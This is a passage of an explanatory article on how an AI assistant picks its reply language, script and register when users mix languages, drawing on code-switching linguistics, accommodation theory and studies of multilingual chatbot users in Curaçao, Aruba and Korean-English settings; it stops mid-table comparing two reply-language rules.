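# How an AI assistant should choose its language and register when users mix languages

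## What is code-switching, and what does an assistant have to decide?

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages, or varieties of one language, within a single conversation, message or sentence. It is ordinary wherever many people speak more than one language, and those people also do it with AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An assistant that receives a mixed message has to choose which language to reply in, and users seldom name the one they want. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined mixed Korean-English conversations and found that about 13% of users did so.

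Here is a message that a Hindi-English bilingual might type:

> Mujhe kal ki meeting reschedule karni hai, can you draft a mail to my manager?

It means "I need to reschedule tomorrow's meeting, can you draft a mail to my manager?" Any Hindi-English bilingual will understand it at once, but how an assistant should reply is much less obvious. It could write the email in English and introduce it in Hindi, do the reverse, or use one language for both. The manager, who will read the email, may not know Hindi.

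### Forms of code-switching

Definitions of code-switching vary in breadth. *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL* (Poplack, 1980), a study of Puerto Rican speakers on one block of East Harlem, New York, defines it as "the alternation of two languages within a single discourse, sentence or constituent" (a constituent is a phrase that works as one grammatical unit). The linguist John Gumperz, quoted in *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), wrote of "two different grammatical systems or subsystems" used in the same exchange. "Subsystems" includes dialects and styles, which makes the definition suitable for assistants, since people also switch between a standard language and a local variety when they type. Many authors use "code-mixing" to mean the same thing, while some reserve it for switches within a sentence.

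Poplack's recordings include examples of the main forms of code-switching. The simplest is the tag, a detachable phrase at the edge of a sentence, as when one of her speakers ends an English sentence with *¿verdad?* ("right?"). A tag can go almost anywhere without affecting the grammar around it. Switches inside a sentence are harder for the speaker because the parts in each language have to fit together grammatically, as in "Why make Carol *sentarse atrás pa' que* everybody has to move" (the Spanish means "sit in the back so that"). People also finish a sentence in one language and begin the next in another, or change language when they take their turn to speak.

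Poplack left a switch out of her count when the other person had changed language and the speaker followed in the next turn. In one example, a speaker mentions in English a dream from the night before, the other person asks in Spanish which number it was about (people on the block played the numbers, a street lottery), and the speaker answers in Spanish. An assistant that copies its user's language normally switches in this way.

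### Matrix and embedded language

The message about the meeting combines two of these forms. It changes language at the comma, and the Hindi clause before the comma contains two English words. Linguists often describe such a clause with two terms from Carol Myers-Scotton's work. The matrix language supplies the clause's grammatical frame, and the embedded language supplies words or phrases that go into the frame. In *Uniform structure*, Myers-Scotton (2005) identifies the matrix language by the order of the elements and, above all, by the endings and prefixes that tie separate parts of the clause together, such as those marking agreement between subject and verb.

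Word for word, the Hindi clause is "to-me tomorrow's meeting reschedule to-do is". The grammar is Hindi, and only *meeting* and *reschedule* are English. The verb comes last, as it does in Hindi, and the person who has to act appears as *mujhe*, "to me", which is how Hindi expresses an obligation. *Karni* has a feminine ending because Hindi speakers treat *meeting* as a feminine noun. *Reschedule* has no ending because the Hindi verb *karna*, "to do", is inflected instead. Bengali speakers build verbs the same way, as in *renovate koreche* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Code-switching*). Hindi is therefore the matrix language here, and English is the embedded language.

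After the comma every word is English, and there is no mixed frame to analyse. Myers-Scotton's model applies to one clause at a time, so it gives no matrix language for the message as a whole. She discusses a South African student who does the same thing, saying "let's say I am a business person and" in English and then continuing in Xhosa. The Xhosa part includes the English verb *improve* between a Xhosa prefix and a Xhosa ending. She thought such data were rare.

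The rule "reply in the matrix language of the request" gives a clear answer, English, for "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", a test question from Oh and colleagues that uses Korean words for "warm-up set" and "exercise" in an English frame. But the rule doesn't settle which language to use for the message about the meeting, which has a Hindi-framed clause and an English one.

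Doğruöz and colleagues report that the criteria for finding a matrix language are ambiguous, and that different methods agree reliably only on sentences with simple insertions. Myers-Scotton herself allows for a "composite" type, in which both languages contribute to the frame, and says it may be the more common one. Poplack describes switching without reference to a dominant language, arguing that speakers tend to switch where the word order of both languages lines up. The term is still useful for describing a reply, which is usually long enough to have an evident main language. The response language is the matrix language of the assistant's reply, whether or not the reply also contains words from another language.

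A single word such as *meeting* may be a borrowing rather than a switch. A borrowed word belongs to its new language even when everyone knows where it came from. In earlier work, Poplack used pronunciation to tell the two apart. *Leo un magazine* ("I read a magazine") counted as code-switching if the speaker pronounced the last word as in English, and as plain Spanish if the speaker pronounced it as in Spanish. Typed text doesn't show pronunciation. Many Hindi speakers would call *meeting* an everyday Hindi word, and might find the formal alternative, *baithak*, stiff in a message about work. The instruction "reply in Hindi" therefore doesn't tell an assistant whether to use everyday words borrowed from English or their more formal Hindi alternatives.

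### Language, dialect, register and script

A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or social group, such as African American English or Cypriot Greek. People switch between dialects much as they switch between languages; Doğruöz and colleagues cite research on switching between Cypriot and standard Greek, and between standard Italian and Italy's regional dialects. Register is the formality and style that suit a situation. An English speaker might write "Could we move our meeting?" to a manager and "can't make it tmrw" to a friend. Each dialect has its own formal and informal registers, so it is a mistake to assume that someone is being casual because they write in African American English.

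In some languages register is part of the grammar. A Hindi speaker asking "how are you?" has to choose between the respectful *aap kaise hain* and the familiar *tum kaise ho*. An assistant that addresses its user in Hindi therefore has to decide how formal to be with them.

A message's script doesn't always match its language. Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but the message about the meeting is entirely in Latin letters, including its Hindi first clause. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Invisible Gap* that the vocabulary, grammar and social register of such romanized text belong to the Indian language, and that it shares only its letters with English. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) traces the habit of romanizing to early computers and phones, whose keyboards and software did not support South Asian scripts.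 *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) attributes it to ease of typing, which helps explain why it has lasted. Romanized text often has no settled spelling, so one person may write *mujhe* and another *mujhay*.

When a person writes in Latin letters, even their language can be unclear. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in their own scripts, Devanagari and Perso-Arabic, but in Latin script they share the same characters and many of the same letter sequences, according to *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025). For example, *Mujhe kal ki meeting reschedule karni hai* could be either Hindi or Urdu. An assistant that converts the sentence to its proper script has to guess the language, and a Pakistani user who gets Devanagari back may be unable to read it.

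### The choices inside one reply

"Which language should the reply be in?" sounds like a single question. For the message about the meeting it contains at least six.

The language of the email matters most, because its reader is not part of the conversation. The user's comfort with a language is poor evidence that the manager can read it. The user words the request for the email in English and calls it "a mail", which hints that the email should be in English. Oh and colleagues found that similar wording mattered when they prepared their Korean-English test. Annotators' expectations depended on whether the word for "essay" was in English or Korean, so they turned requests to write an essay into plain questions. English is probably the right language for the email, but this is still a guess.

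The case for replying in English would be stronger if the user had pasted in the manager's English invitation and asked in Hindi for an answer to it. That would be an instruction-content mismatch, where a request in one language concerns a text in another. Oh and colleagues divide these requests by task. Someone who wants a text explained or summarized presumably wants the explanation in the language of the instruction, while someone who wants a text edited or continued wants the result in the language of the text, since a letter that begins in English should not end in Korean. By the same reasoning, a reply to an English invitation should be in English. But the user's actual message includes no such text, so there is no existing language to preserve.

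The remarks around the email, such as "Here is the draft" or a question about the new date, are for the user alone. Oh and colleagues separate such remarks from the requested text when they score replies, and the separation is just as useful when designing them. *Zaroor, yeh raha draft* ("Sure, here's the draft") followed by an email in office English is a coherent reply, although a crude language detector might flag it as inconsistent.

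An assistant also has to decide how much to mix languages and which terms to keep. *Yeh raha draft* has one English word in a Hindi frame, and the assistant could replace that word with *masauda*, the formal Hindi word for a draft. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a global choice, the matrix language of the explanation, from a local one, whether a particular expression should stay in its original language. Its example is the Korean *imo*, "auntie", which loses some of its connotations in translation and can stay Korean inside an English explanation. Similarly, if the user were moving the meeting because of a *griha pravesh*, the ceremony for entering a new home, an English email might keep the Hindi term or say "a family ceremony", depending on who the manager is.

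If the reply includes any Hindi, the assistant also has to choose a script. Latin letters match what the user typed. Devanagari is the standard script for Hindi, but the assistant would then have to decide whether to write *meeting* as मीटिंग or leave it in Latin letters. Sharma and colleagues count a switch to the native script as a failure when the user expects romanized text, even if the meaning is unchanged. The choice of script depends on the choice of language, since a reply entirely in English contains no Hindi to write.

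Finally, the assistant has to decide how formal to be, separately for the email and for its own remarks. The user's message is quick and informal, and that tone may suit the remarks, but an email to a manager should usually be more formal.

### Four policies

An assistant's developer can settle these choices case by case or adopt a general policy. Four come up repeatedly.

To mirror is to reply with the same languages, mixture and style that the user used. A mirrored reply might be *Zaroor, yeh raha draft, please check kar lijiye* ("Sure, here's the draft, please check it"), in Latin letters. The advantages of mirroring are that it treats the user's way of writing as legitimate and relies on languages the user has just shown some command of. The literature that Bush and colleagues review also includes a more active approach, in which a chatbot nudges users towards mixing languages.

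An assistant normalizes when it replies in one standard language, whatever mixture the user chose. Here that could mean English throughout, or standard Hindi in Devanagari for the remarks. The advantage is that the user knows which language to expect and other people can read the reply. Bush and colleagues cite research that describes voice assistants as monolingual by default, which amounts to normalizing even if no one deliberately chose it.

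The assistant can ask the user, for instance, "Should the mail be in English or in Hindi?" The argument for asking is that the user knows things the message leaves out, especially which language the manager reads.

An assistant that adapts gradually starts with a cautious guess and revises it as it learns more from the conversation. It might introduce the draft in English, notice that the next two messages are almost entirely in Hindi, and start using more Hindi in its remarks. The argument for doing this is that one message is weak evidence about a person. Jang and colleagues point out that people may use phrases from another language they know (L2) in a request, or even frame the request in that language, and still follow a long explanation more easily in their first or strongest language (L1). Earlier turns can reveal this, for example when someone asks for a simpler explanation or misunderstands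 an idiom.

An assistant can apply different policies to different parts of a reply. It can mirror the user in its remarks and write the email in formal English. It can also ask the user only about the email.

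## How do people settle on a language with each other?

Bilingual people face a version of the assistant's problem whenever they meet a stranger. For more than fifty years, linguists and social psychologists have studied how they choose a language, mostly in speech. Some of their theories explain why people move towards or away from each other's language, while others explain what a particular switch means to listeners.

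### Convergence, divergence and maintenance

Accommodation means adjusting one's speech to the other person. The social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues began developing what is now called communication accommodation theory in the early 1970s. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) defines three basic strategies. People converge when they become more like the other person, diverge when they accentuate the difference, and maintain when they carry on as before, whatever the other person does. All three apply to accent, speed and gesture as well as to the choice of language. An assistant that mirrors its user is converging, while one that answers every message in standard English is maintaining, at least from the point of view of a user who mixes.

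*Towards a theory of interpersonal accommodation through language* (Giles, Taylor and Bourhis, 1973) reports the founding experiment, which tested 80 bilingual English Canadians one at a time. Each heard a tape of a French Canadian describing a picture and sketched it from his description. The researchers made sure the listeners knew that he had a choice of language. The same man recorded four versions: in French, in a mixture of French and English, in fluent English and in non-fluent English. Each listener heard one version, rated the speaker and his performance, and then recorded a description of a second picture for him to draw later.

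Giles, Taylor and Bourhis predicted that the more effort listeners thought the man was making for them, the better they would think of him and the more effort they would make in return. The ratings and the recordings confirmed both predictions. The predictions were about effort, not simply similarity. A French Canadian who struggles through a description in English is visibly doing the listener a favour.

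People also adapt their language to strangers. In a 1997 experiment with 482 participants, a woman stopped pedestrians in Montreal and asked for directions in either French or English. Bourhis, Montaruli and Amiot report in *Language planning and French-English bilingual communication* that French and English speakers alike overwhelmingly answered in the language she had used.

People converge partly because they want others to like or approve of them, and partly because a shared language is easier to follow. Power affects who adjusts. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland cite research from Taiwan in which salespeople converged to their customers more than customers did to them, since the customers held more of the economic power. Converging toward one person can also alienate others. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Ogay (2007) imagine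 a student who adopts a professor's way of speaking. The professor may think him competent, while other students who overhear him may think him a traitor.

People often diverge to protect a group identity. Giles and colleagues describe an experiment with adults in Wales who were learning Welsh. A man with a very English accent asked them survey questions and at one point challenged them for learning a "dying language with a dismal future". Their Welsh accents grew broader as they answered, and some added Welsh words. One woman said nothing for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. In a Belgian study, a French speaker asked Flemish students a hostile question in English. Half switched to Flemish, but only when they had known from the start that he opposed Flemish aims and the investigator had stressed which group each side belonged to. When he asked it in French,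 nearly all switched.

Divergence isn't always hostile. Gallois and colleagues mention bilinguals who exaggerate their foreign accent so that others will put any breach of manners down to their being foreign. Maintenance, similarly, can be inattention or a quiet way of asserting an identity. In extreme cases, people who could easily speak the other person's language keep to their own, knowing that the other person can't speak it.

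### When convergence goes wrong

Convergence doesn't always please people, so the theory doesn't give an assistant a simple rule to mirror the user. In *Attribution Processes and Interpersonal Accommodation in a Bilingual Setting*, Simard, Giles and Taylor had English Canadians speak French or English to French Canadians, and varied what the listeners knew about the reasons for the choice. Some listeners knew nothing about the speaker's command of French, some knew that he could speak it, and some knew that outside pressure had decided his choice. According to Gallois and colleagues, listeners liked convergence when they thought the speaker wanted to break down a cultural barrier, but did not react well when they attributed it to pressure. A listener who thinks that someone is copying their accent to make fun of it will react even worse.

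Over-accommodation is adjusting to someone so much, or on such a wrong guess about them, that they feel patronized or mocked. It often begins with a stereotype. Gallois and colleagues give the example of "foreigner talk", the loud, simplified speech that some people use to "help" foreigners, who often can't understand it. Giles and colleagues describe nurses who used baby talk with some groups of elderly residents, whatever the residents' abilities. Residents who could manage for themselves found it demeaning, but some with much lower abilities found it comforting. So whether a way of speaking is over-accommodation depends on who is listening.

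Speakers who try to match each other may misjudge how the other person talks. In research that Gallois and colleagues summarize, people of unequal status talked in pairs. The lower-status speakers talked faster and made their accents more standard because they expected important people to talk like that. The higher-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard. Their speech became less alike on objective measures, though they all thought they were converging.

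Converging on another person's language can also create distance. In 1989 the anthropologist Kathryn Woolard reported a norm in Spain that Catalan was for use between Catalans. Giles and Ogay explain that Castilian (Spanish) speakers who tried to speak Catalan often got an answer in Castilian, and felt rebuffed even though the other person had converged on their language. An assistant could make the same mistake with a learner who writes in imperfect French, if it detected that the learner's first language was English and replied in English to be helpful.

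An assistant can also pick the right language but the wrong variety of it. French-speaking Swiss learn standard German at school, but German-speaking Swiss speak local dialects and often don't identify with the standard. According to Giles and Ogay, many of these dialect speakers would rather risk speaking French than have a French speaker address them in standard German.

### What a switch can mean

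Accommodation theory is mostly about whether speakers make their speech more like the other person's, make it less similar or leave it unchanged. Switching languages can also serve a more specific purpose at that point in the conversation. Gumperz observes in *Conversational code switching* that speakers often use their second language to repeat what they have just said or to reply to someone else.

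Gumperz distinguished situational from metaphorical switching. In situational switching, people change language because the situation has changed. Argenter, in *Rhetoric codeswitching and its interpretation in social interaction*, gives the example of Catalan speakers who move to Spanish when a Spanish speaker joins them. In metaphorical switching, the situation stays the same and the speaker uses the other language for its associations. In Gumperz's view, as Auer (1984) explains in *On the Meaning of Conversational Code-Switching*, these associations arise because most bilingual communities treat the minority language as a "we code", associated with friends and informal activities, and the majority language as a "they code", used for more formal dealings with outsiders. Someone who repeats a command in the other language may therefore turn it into a warning. Gumperz (1982), in *Discourse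 Strategies*, also discusses a message given in both codes, whose meaning shifts subtly depending on which code comes first.

Auer thinks this distinction is a continuum. Every turn changes the situation a little, and every switch adds to what people associate with each language, so neither the situation nor a language's meaning is fixed in advance. His examples come from Italian children growing up in Konstanz, Germany. A boy called Niccolò shouts up to a friend's window in Italian, asking him to come down. After four seconds with no answer, he asks in German whether the friend is allowed to come. In another recording, a child asks in German what something is, gets no answer, and asks again in Italian. Changing language in either direction marks the question as a second attempt. The direction seems not to matter, although it should if "we" and "they" codes explained these switches.

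Auer calls switches like these discourse-related, meaning that they organize the talk, for example by marking a repetition, a quotation or a change of addressee. Participant-related switches reflect which language a speaker or listener prefers or can use. A switch can be both. In *The Social Meaning of Bilingual Talk*, Auer discusses a Russian-speaking market seller who knows little Estonian and puts uninflected Estonian words for noodles and nuts into her Russian sentences. Her Estonian customer would have understood the Russian words. Her mixing reflects her limited Estonian, but it is also a courtesy, and Estonian customers take it as one.

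Carol Myers-Scotton, who developed the matrix language model, also has a theory of why people switch. As Bush and colleagues summarize it, an encounter usually has an unmarked choice, the language people expect in that setting. A speaker who makes a marked choice departs from that expectation, perhaps to signal a change in the relationship, such as more distance. When the expected language isn't clear, people make what Myers-Scotton calls exploratory choices. They try a language, see how the other person responds, and perhaps try another. The market customer may have been doing this when she asked for ketchup in Estonian, then moved to Russian, which she took to be the seller's preferred language. The seller gladly went along.

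Mixing languages can be the normal, or unmarked, choice. Auer reports that this is the case for many second- and third-generation Turkish-German bilinguals, and that for many of them speaking only Turkish would stand out. Most people in Luxembourg speak both Luxembourgish and French, yet alternating between the two in one conversation would be marked there. Knowing that people speak two languages is therefore not enough to predict whether mixing them will seem normal.

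The linguist Allan Bell based his 1984 theory of audience design partly on recordings of New Zealand newsreaders who worked for two radio stations. The same newsreaders pronounced the same sounds differently depending on the station, and the best explanation was who was listening. Bell argued that speakers design their style mainly for the person they are addressing, less for other people they know to be listening, and less again for those who might overhear. Speakers may also adopt the style of an absent group they want to identify with. In *Strategic ambiguity*, Heller, who studied how people in Montreal negotiate a language, similarly includes third parties among those whose presumed language a speaker takes into account.

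### Different theories, different replies

The choice of theory matters a great deal for the Hindi-English bilingual's message, *Mujhe kal ki meeting reschedule karni hai, can you draft a mail to my manager?* Accommodation theory alone would suggest that the assistant move towards the user by mixing Hindi and English in its remarks. On Auer's account, the change of language at the comma may only separate the background from the request, so the English half would be poor evidence that the user wants a reply in English. On Myers-Scotton's account, the language of the email would depend on what people at this user's workplace expect in an email to a manager. In Bell's theory, the manager is the audience of the email and the user is the audience of everything around it, which supports treating the two parts separately.

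The disagreement is sharper when the switch is small. Suppose a user writes:

> My manager said "kal tak chahiye". How do I tell her politely that I can't?

The Hindi, which means "I need it by tomorrow", is a quotation from the manager. An assistant that replied in a mixture of Hindi and English would be mistaking the quotation for a preference. The assistant should reply in English, and might repeat the Hindi phrase if it needs to refer to the manager's words.

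Suppose a Spanish speaker asks in English how to descale the *alcachofa* in the shower. The word means "artichoke", but in Spain it is also the ordinary word for a shower head. The user probably doesn't know the English term. Repeating *alcachofa* in the reply would do little harm, but the user wouldn't learn the English word. A better reply would give the instructions in English and call it a "shower head".

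Now compare this message:

> Got the job yaar!! Bahut khush hoon, what should I do first?

*Yaar* is roughly "mate", and the Hindi sentence means "I'm so happy". The user is probably talking as they would to a friend, since they aren't quoting anyone or making up for a missing word. A formal English reply that began "Congratulations on your new position" could seem cold. The case for mirroring is strongest here because the style of the message is part of what the user is expressing.

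An assistant can't separate these cases by the proportion of Hindi or Spanish words in a message alone, but it often can by the surrounding grammar. Doğruöz and colleagues point out that quotations tend to follow verbs of saying, calls for attention come with forms of address, and repetitions put the same content in both languages, one after the other. But they also cite evidence that Czech-English bilinguals speaking Czech tend to switch to English for words that carry a lot of information. Auer also allows for mixing that has no pragmatic purpose, so an assistant that looked for a reason behind every switch would sometimes invent one.

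A user's stated language preference should count for more than any of these signals. Giles and colleagues recall French Canadian shoppers in 1970s Montreal who used fluent English to ask English-speaking shop assistants for someone who spoke French. Anyone who judged by the language of the request would have wrongly concluded that these shoppers preferred English.

### Do human norms carry over to machines?

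All of these theories describe people talking to people. The best-known argument for extending them to machines is the "computers as social actors" view, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1990s. In one of their experiments, people worked with a computer and then evaluated its performance. They gave kinder answers when the same computer asked for the evaluation than when a different one did, yet they denied that a computer deserved politeness. Nass concluded that people apply social rules to machines out of habit, without believing the machines are people. On this view, a bilingual user who feels snubbed when a shopkeeper ignores their Hindi may also feel snubbed by an assistant that does the same, even if they know it is software.

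Accommodation theory extends well to AI assistants because half of it is about the listener. Gallois and colleagues give a listener's perceptions more weight than what an outside observer would measure. A reply that a user perceives as warm or patronizing affects the user whether or not the assistant intended anything. People also don't need to belong to the same community to adapt to each other. Auer describes a shop assistant in Moldova who is serving one customer in Romanian when another asks her in Russian for light bulbs. She switches to Russian at once, although none of the three know each other and they probably don't all belong to one speech community. A user might want much the same adjustment from an AI assistant.

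Bush and colleagues studied university students in Curaçao and Aruba, who use up to four languages. The students reported feeling no less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, which the researchers had not expected. Earlier research they review found that users adapt to the way a chatbot mixes languages, as they might with a person.

The case against starts with the 1973 experiment, in which listeners responded to the speaker's effort. An assistant that writes Hindi as readily as English makes no visible effort. People can also switch languages to show that they belong to a group. This works because the speaker grew up somewhere, belongs to that group and may lose standing with another group by speaking as they do. An assistant has no such history and no standing to lose. If it calls a user *yaar* ("friend") without being one, the user may hear an imitation of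 their community. Gallois and colleagues predict that people judge accommodation more favourably when it comes from a member of their own group, and an assistant doesn't belong to any group.

How people treat machines may also change. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment on politeness to computers and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. She suggested that the effect might hold only for new technology. Fluent chatbots are newer and much more like people than the machines in either experiment, so this result doesn't settle how people respond to them. But it does make the 1990s findings weak support for claims about users today.

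Much of the dispute is about solidarity, and the other functions of language choice apply more easily to an assistant. A reply in a language the user understands well is useful whoever wrote it. A quotation typed to a machine is still a quotation, so the assistant has to interpret it as a human reader would. Both points hold even if the assistant has no identity. Whether an assistant can express closeness by switching languages is much less certain, and depends on how users take the attempt.

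Another difference is that the language a user writes in may not be the one they prefer. Bush and colleagues describe two opposite expectations. If people have no default language for talking to chatbots, they should follow the topic and the chatbot's own language. If they carry over a habit of using one dominant language with technology, that language should prevail whatever the topic. In the study, English dominated, but students used more of their other languages when they discussed local food and culture, which gives some support to both expectations. Bush and colleagues also cite research in which multilingual users avoided languages that they didn't expect a conversational agent to handle. Like the speakers of unequal status, these users converge towards a stereotype, in this case of a machine. If an assistant replies to such a user in English, it will seem to confirm that English was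 the right choice, even if the user would have preferred to write in Papiamentu.

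## How do people mix languages with an assistant, and which language do they expect back?

Most of what researchers know about multilingual people and chatbots comes from surveys, chat logs and experiments that vary the chatbot's behaviour. Bush and colleagues gave people in Curaçao and Aruba a chatbot, let them choose the language and recorded what they typed. Many people on these two Caribbean islands use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole. The creole is called Papiamentu on Curaçao and Papiamento on Aruba ("Papiamentu/o" covers both), and is spelled differently on each island. It has at most about 350,000 speakers, and major translation systems added the two varieties only in 2022 and 2024, so a student might well doubt that a chatbot could handle it.

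### Switching between messages

Between April and June 2026, 42 students at the islands' two universities had two five-minute conversations each, the first about their studies and careers and the second about local food and traditions. For comparison, 20 students from abroad at an English-language medical school on Curaçao later did the same. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It opened every conversation in English and was instructed to write each later reply entirely in the language of the student's latest message. The students knew they could answer in any language and switch whenever they liked.

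Only 13 of the 479 messages from the 42 students contained more than one language, and the share ranged from 1.6% to 3.2% depending on the topic and the chatbot. Twelve of the 13 mixed English with another language. In the other, a student described in Papiamentu a plan to become a teacher and ended with the Dutch for "policy/education inspection".

The Hindi-English message about rescheduling a meeting would therefore have been rare in these conversations. Such a message may still be ordinary among Hindi-English bilinguals, since communities differ in how normal they find mixing. The students' messages also averaged only about 6 to 11 words, which leaves little room for a second language.

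Changing language from one message to the next was more common. Depending on the topic and the chatbot, between 28% and 67% of the students did so at least once in a conversation, though the median number of switches was never above 1.5. When they talked about food and traditions, they often switched from English to Papiamentu/o and back. A chatbot that chose its language after the first message and never changed it would have missed these switches. Bush and colleagues recommend that assistants identify the language of each new message and reply in that language.

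Almost all the switches came just after the chatbot had asked a new question. This is only limited evidence that the questions prompted the switches, because the chatbot was instructed to end every turn with a question.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that students would use more Dutch and English when discussing university and more Papiamentu/o and Spanish when discussing local culture. The share of messages in Papiamentu/o or Spanish rose from 15% in the first conversation to 24% in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The share in Dutch or English fell from 78% to 67%, which was just short of significance after correction for two comparisons (p = 0.056).

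The overall figures also combine different results for the two chatbots. Among the 18 students who used GPT-5.5, the share of messages in Papiamentu/o and Spanish rose significantly, from 3% in the first conversation to 22% in the second. Among the 24 who used Llama 4 Maverick, it was 24% in the first and 25% in the second. These results don't establish that GPT-5.5 led students to use their other languages more, because the researchers did not assign the chatbots at random. Each student used whichever one was available at their session, and the two groups of students may have differed.

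The students from abroad showed a similar shift. English made up 99% of their messages about university and 87% of their messages about culture, a significant drop, and the languages that replaced it included Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish. However, everyone in both samples talked about university first. By the second conversation they had had five minutes to find out what the chatbot could do, which may have made some of them more willing to try other languages, whatever the topic. Topic is still a plausible explanation, since it matches what the students from the islands said about their lives outside the study, but only a study that varied the order could separate the effect of topic from the effect of order.

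### Languages that users hold back

The same students named the language they mainly used in different settings. Most chose Papiamentu/o for family (74%) and friends (83%), and Dutch for university (60%). For AI, 67% chose English, which didn't come first in any other setting. The chatbot's English opening probably raised the amount of English in the conversations, but most students were already in the habit of using English with AI.

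One explanation is that people write in the language they think the machine will understand. Choi, Lee and Lee interviewed and worked with multilingual users for a 2023 study presented at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. As Bush and colleagues summarize it, these users thought of conversational agents as monolingual, avoided languages they expected an agent to fail at, and changed how they spoke after an exchange went wrong. They cared more about whether an agent understood their mixed input than whether it mixed languages itself, and they wanted to know which languages it could handle.

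People may also avoid mixing because they can't predict which language the reply will be in. Zhu and Zhao's *What is Jiaozi* reports interviews with 10 regular chatbot users at a university, whose first languages included Arabic, Portuguese, Farsi and Bangla. One, a Mandarin speaker with near-native English, had no complaint about the agent's Chinese but avoided putting even a few Chinese words into English prompts because the agent might then write its whole reply in Chinese.

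Experience with AI may make people more cautious about mixing languages. In Curaçao and Aruba, students who rated themselves as more familiar with AI switched languages less often. Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users have learned that English gets better results, which fits what Choi and colleagues' participants reported. But the finding about familiarity is tentative, because it comes from an unplanned analysis of only 35 students.

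In a few exchanges, the chatbot used a language the student hadn't chosen, and the students reacted differently. One student wrote in English about eating *bonchi* (beans). The chatbot, contrary to its instructions, asked its next question in Dutch, and the student continued in Dutch. Another wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and *pastechi*, a local pastry. The chatbot answered in Spanish, and the student told it, in English, to speak Papiamentu. A third wrote two words of Dutch, received a reply that mixed Dutch with Papiamentu, and said in English that they hadn't understood the question.

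These cases show that the language of a message may not be the one the user prefers. The first student's Dutch would look like a free choice in a chat log, but the chatbot had already set the language. The second student demanded Papiamentu in English, so an assistant that matched the language of the latest message would reply in English. An explicit request for a language has to override that rule, even when the request is in a third language.

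The survey evidence on how people feel about switching languages is weaker than these examples. The students reported being no less comfortable switching with a chatbot than with a person, but this result rests on a single question. The survey also asked the reverse question, and students who agreed with one version should have disagreed with the other, but the answers to the two were essentially unrelated. Bush and colleagues think comfort may depend on the situation, so that neither a chatbot nor a person is always easier to switch with. The students may also have found the questions confusing.

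### How often users name a language

Much of this uncertainty arises because users often don't say which language they want. Oh and colleagues looked for such instructions in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Among 335 conversations that mixed Korean and English, 45 named the desired language. Many of these were translation requests, in which users almost have to name one. In the other 290, the model had to infer the language from context.

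Two patterns recurred. Some messages had sentences in one language with words from the other. Others had instructions in one language and content in the other, which can happen without mixing languages within any sentence. The second pattern is what one would expect from people who work with English documents and think in Korean.

The count can't show how common mixing is, because it included only conversations that mixed languages. It also doesn't show why the other users said nothing about language. Some presumably thought it was obvious which language they expected back. Others may have been happy with either, or may not have thought about it until the reply arrived.

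### The language people expect back

To find out whether the expected reply language is obvious, Oh and colleagues recruited three native speakers of Korean and three of English, each with at least a basic command of the other language. These annotators read a request, said which language they would expect in reply, and judged how bad it would be to get the other one. They rated a mismatch as trivial if they wouldn't bother to try again, uncomfortable if they would start specifying the language in later messages, and critical if they would reject the reply and ask for a new one in the right language.

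The first set of requests had a clear matrix language, meaning the language that frames the sentence. The researchers took 299 ordinary questions and had GPT-4o put noun phrases from one language into a sentence framed in the other. The expected reply was in the matrix language, so the English-framed question about warm-up sets called for an English answer. The annotators rated a reply in the wrong language as uncomfortable or critical for over 92% of the questions.

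The second set covered instruction-content mismatches, using 60 instructions based on real ones from WildChat. Here the expected language depended on the task:

| What the user asks for | Example | Expected language |
|---|---|---|
| Help in understanding a text | "Explain in simple terms the following content" | The language of the instruction |
| A changed or continued text | "Please recompose this with more details" | The language of the text |

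Someone who pastes an English passage about sampling bias and asks in Korean whether an AI wrote it should therefore get a Korean answer. A request to draft a reply to an update belongs in the second row, because the people who wrote the update will presumably read the reply. For over 90% of these instructions, at least two annotators rated a mismatch as uncomfortable or critical.

The task rule helps an assistant choose a language when counting words would mislead it. If a user pastes an English report below a Korean instruction to summarize it, the summary should be in Korean, even if the report is a hundred times longer than the instruction.

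The figures of over 90% cover only requests on which at least two annotators agreed about the expected language. Oh and colleagues dropped the rest and did not analyse the disagreements. They kept 57 of the 60 requests with Korean instructions about an English text, and 54 of those with English instructions about a Korean text. Before this filtering, they had also reworded essay requests as questions. The ratings therefore show that people mind getting the wrong language when the right one is fairly clear, but not how often it is clear. Annotators had the most trouble agreeing on writing tasks, which include the email to the manager.

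The annotators were also judging requests they had not written and replies they had not received. Someone who says they would reject a reply in the wrong language might just read it if they were in a hurry.

The evidence for the matrix-language rule has another weakness. Oh and colleagues describe their annotators as native speakers with a basic command of the *embedded* language, which implies that each judged questions framed in their own first language. An English speaker who expects an English reply to an English-framed question may be going by the question's grammar, or may just prefer to read English. Only questions framed in the writer's second language can distinguish these explanations.

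### The same question from different people

Jang and colleagues studied that case with a test called PULSE. It reuses Oh and colleagues' mixed Korean-English questions but pairs each one with several imaginary users. Each user has a first language and a limited, working or native-level command of a second, which the assistant has to infer from an earlier conversation.

Under the researchers' rule, if a user's L2 is limited or working, the reply's matrix language should be their L1, whatever the question's matrix language. If their L2 is native-level, the reply should follow the question's matrix language, because people equally at ease in both languages don't need an explanation in their L1. In either case, the reply may include words from the other language.

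The two rules often agree. They differ when someone with a weaker L2 uses it to frame a question, as with the English-framed question about warm-up sets:

| Who asks the English-framed question | Reply under Oh and colleagues' rule | Reply under Jang and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| An English speaker with any level of Korean | English | English |
| A Korean speaker with native-level English | English | English |
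| A Korean speaker with limited or working English | English | Korean |

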